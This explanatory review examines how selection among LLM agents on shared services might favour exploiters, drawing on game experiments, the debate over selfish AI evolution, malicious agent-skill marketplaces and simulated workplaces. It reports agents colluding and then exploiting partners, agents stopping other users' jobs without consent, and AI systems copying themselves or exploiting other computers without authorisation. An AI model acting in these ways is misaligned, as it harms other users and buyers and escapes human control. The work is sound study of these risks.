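| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
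| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed 20 units at a risk of 10 percent, but not why some models kept contributing when it could no longer affect the outcome. When five scripted partners contributed the maximum in every round, Grok still contributed an average of 16.2 units after the outcome was certain, and Qwen contributed 8.1.

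The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best play happened to be an equal share. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which of two strategies would earn more at a given risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

Such fixed habits make these models more like the types in evolutionary theory than like players who calculate their best move. If an operator introduces a charge, the agents may therefore carry on as before, and the mix may shift only as users notice the cost and change the prompt or the model.

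### Agents that respond to each other

In other experiments, agents did adjust to their opponents. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received a share proportional to it. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2 units and both bid 0.5, each earns 0.5 and neither can earn more by changing only its own bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9.

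An agent whose prompt told it to maximise its payoff in the current round ended up bidding 0.5. Agents cooperated when the prompt described a ten-round game, explained that lower bids would help everyone and recommended signalling with a low bid. In one such game, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second bid 0.2. The first reasoned that it should stay at 0.1 because its payoff had risen from 0.5 to 0.57. The second earned 1.13, so a user who compared the two assistants would have copied the second.

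The cooperative outcome therefore depends on whether agents retaliate. The best reply to an agent that always bids 0.1 is a bid of about 0.35, which earns 1.21 while the low bidder earns 0.35. Two agents that both bid 0.35 earn 0.65 each. Together with the payoff when both bid 0.1, these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Bidding 0.35 earns more whichever of the two bids the opponent makes, so agents that bid 0.35 would replace agents that bid 0.1.

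Yao and colleagues also tested a Cournot game, in which producers choose how much to make and each earns less per unit as total output rises. Two agents started at the selfish equilibrium of 5 units each. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75, the output that maximizes their joint profit. When the researchers made the opponent produce 5.625 in round six, the agent raised its output to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut to 2.5. Near the end it exploited its partner, producing 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25 in the tenth. This cooperation benefits the producers but raises prices for buyers, so a market operator might not want it to last.

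In groups of more than two, the agents cooperated only when they could see what each of the others did. When they saw only the total, they acted erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, although the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. Anonymous assistants on a shared service also see only the total. Yao and colleagues show only a few runs, all with one family of models, so their results are better evidence that such behaviour is possible than of how common it is.

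The assumption that agents decide independently also fails for language models. Ezaki and colleagues tried to prevent nine agents from crowding onto one server by giving each a private number. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 7.25 of eight possible jobs when the numbers differed within the group, compared with 5.12 when all nine agents had the same number. The agents chose the larger server almost equally often in both conditions (158 and 160 of 216 decisions), so the difference came from which agents made the same choice at the same time. An operator who knew only how often each type held back could therefore misjudge how often the service would fail, and the risk is greatest when most assistants run on the same model.

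Agents may cooperate more when they know they are similar. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a score for how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without this score, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. Six of them cooperated fully once the score was high enough, usually between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and not at all at 100. Some models also responded to scores that were random noise, so an exploiter could take advantage of them by faking a high score.

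The outcome then depends on how well agents can identify exploiters. Suppose cooperators always recognise one another and defect against anyone they identify as an exploiter, but a fraction e of exploiters pass as cooperators. With the usual payoffs, cooperators take over only if their share starts above e/(2 − 3e). That threshold is 6 percent if one exploiter in ten passes and 27 percent if three in ten do. If half pass, cooperators cannot take over from any starting mix. A marketplace that certifies agents would therefore need to know how many exploiters it certifies as well as how many it turns away.

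### The dispute over selection in AI markets

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether markets will select for harmful agents. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet the evolutionary conditions of variation, transmission and selection. Selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or when others return favours. He therefore expects competition to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

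Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept the conditions but not the conclusion. Breeding also satisfies the conditions, yet breeders have produced gentle, obedient dogs, because they rarely let aggressive ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so systems that show signs of selfishness should be at a disadvantage. Engineers also borrow features from competing products and redesign whole systems at once, which makes the process less like blind evolution. They agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

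Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. Boudry replied that they overstate how close the dangerous scenario is, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in silicon as well as in biology.

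Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

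The breeder scenario is enough to produce exploitation between assistants. Each user chooses an assistant for what it does for that user and hardly notices the delays it causes others. Boudry and Friederich themselves observe that some breeds of dog are vicious towards everyone except their owner, and that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. Similarly, an assistant can obey its user while exploiting others on a shared service. Thousands of users choose separately, so no one controls the mix even though people control every copy. The arithmetic market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* showed that a payment rule can spread a trait no one asked for.

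This doesn't establish Hendrycks's stronger claim that competition will produce systems that seek power for themselves. An assistant that takes too many requests because its user rewards speed would stop if the user or operator rewarded something else. Boudry and Friederich's argument is therefore most convincing where the person who chooses the agent also suffers the consequences of its behaviour, or where an operator can penalise that person for it.

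Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators need measurable thresholds to act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. They propose assessing whether the system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do. On a shared service, one useful measurement would be how much better exploiters do than cooperators while exploiters are rare, because it shows, before they have done much harm, whether they can spread.

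### Evidence from live systems

The closest field data come from marketplaces for agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with program code, that users add to their agents. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a snapshot of 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 (0.16 percent) were malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the marketplaces' own automatic scans flag far more skills as suspicious, with 46.8 percent on ClawHub, 23 percent on Skills.sh and 6 percent on SkillsDirectory. It leaves open whether such figures reflect many malicious skills or many false alarms. A ban based on these scans could therefore remove many honest publishers.

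Even a correct count of malicious skills would not give the share of exploiters in the theory's sense. A malicious skill mainly harms the person who installs it, while an exploiter takes from other people's cooperative agents to benefit its own user. The publisher of a malicious skill also gets the payoff and makes the copies, rather than users adopting the skill after seeing it do well for someone else. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a single actor accounted for 54.1 percent of the observed malicious activity, so one publisher's decisions could change the total considerably.

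The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them, but removal may not last. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, counting copies of the same skill separately. Malicious publishers often uploaded many skills at once and reissued them under new names. This resembles a mutation–selection balance. If 100 malicious skills appear each month and each remains for half a month, about 50 are available at any time, even if the marketplace eventually removes every one. Removing each skill in half the time would reduce that number to about 25.

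New listings can also change the mix faster than selection does. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites two crawls of the same marketplace, which found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. Part of the increase may come from a more thorough crawl. If all of it was growth, almost four fifths of the skills on offer in January were new. If 2 percent of the old skills and 5 percent of the new ones were exploitative, the overall share would then have risen from 2 to 4.4 percent without any users switching.

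The same study shows why counting listings is not enough to predict the mix. Its sample of 6,309 listings excludes the most popular skills because they were already under scrutiny, and unused skills because they put nobody at risk. ClawHub displays download counts, and the other marketplace in the study displays stars. If users choose what is already popular, a type can spread because of an early lead, even if it earns its users no more than the alternatives.

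For shared services, the evidence is mainly reports of incidents. The crawlers that Willis and colleagues mention took some code-hosting sites offline, but the outages don't show what proportion of crawlers were aggressive or whether the aggressive ones collected more data. Researchers would need the same information about social networks of agents, such as Moltbook, which Kundu and colleagues list among the places where agents already interact. None of these sources tracks both the shares of the types and their payoffs over time in a live system, so they can't be used to test whether a real population has a stable mix.

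Paliskara and colleagues come closer to measuring realistic payoffs, though in simulated workplaces. In their 77 scenarios, they also compared teams of separate agents with a single coordinator on managing a clinic's calendar, group bookings and a queue for merging code before a deadline. Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value in the merge queue, compared with 92 percent for the coordinator. In the group bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

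On the shared computing budget, agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. These differences could matter a great deal under selection, but each team in the published comparisons ran on a single model. To predict which model would spread, researchers would need to run different models on the same budget and score each user separately.

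Comparing average results for teams that share a coordinator and teams in which every user has a separate agent doesn't show what the first user to leave the coordinator would gain, which also matters for the prediction. Suppose everyone shares a coordinator and one user switches to a separate agent that takes whatever it can. If that user does better than before, others have a reason to follow, and the group may end up with separate agents even though everyone did better with the coordinator.

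Small changes to a platform can change payoffs. Paliskara and colleagues reran group bookings in which Claude Opus 5 teams had failed to honour a request. The reruns succeeded in 45.5 percent of cases when nothing was changed, and in 73.1 percent when the platform required agents to read their messages before completing a booking. Agents had often made the booking before the relevant message reached them, so much of what looked like disregard for other users was a problem of timing, which an operator would not have addressed by removing those agents as exploiters.

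### New models before the mix settles

A population may not have time to reach the predicted mix. Suppose that exploiters earn more than cooperators by a tenth of the payoff range, and that each user compares assistants with one other user a month. With the selection strength that Willis and colleagues use in their main simulations, exploiters would take about 88 months to grow from 10 to 90 percent of the population, or about ten months if selection were ten times stronger. Providers may release new models several times in either period.

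A new model release can reverse the direction in which a population changes. Under the payoffs tabulated for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population with 5 percent cooperative agents moves towards aggression with the Default strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, but towards cooperation with those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. If users upgraded before the cooperative agents disappeared, a forecast based on the older model would be wrong, even if its payoffs had been exact.

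Old and new models also meet each other, so each new model adds more pairings to measure. Three models with two attitudes each make six types and 21 pairings, including each type with itself. A fourth model raises this to 36. Users don't all upgrade at once. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* notes Anthropic's assurance that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime, so users who stay with that version keep it in the population until the company withdraws it.

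Other changes happen all at once. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that one product, Claude Code, would write more than 20 percent of public commits on GitHub by the end of 2026. Suppose a product had 20 percent of the users in a population with 60 percent cooperators and a threshold of 50 percent. If a new default turned all its users from cooperators into exploiters, the share of cooperators would fall to 40 percent in a day, and imitation would then continue the decline. In a population with a stable mix, the same default would disturb the mix only temporarily if the payoffs stayed the same.

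The direction and speed of change over the next few months are easier to predict than the final mix. The operator can measure the exploiters' current lead in payoffs, estimate how quickly users respond to it, and repeat both measurements after each major release. Frequent releases can also make a mix look stable when it isn't. Suppose exploiters' payoffs lead by 10 percent of the payoff range for eight months, then trail by 20 percent for four. At the selection strength of Willis and colleagues' main simulations, exploiters would end the year with almost the same share they started with. Someone who checked only in January and December would see a constant mix, even though the payoffs had favored one side or the other all year.
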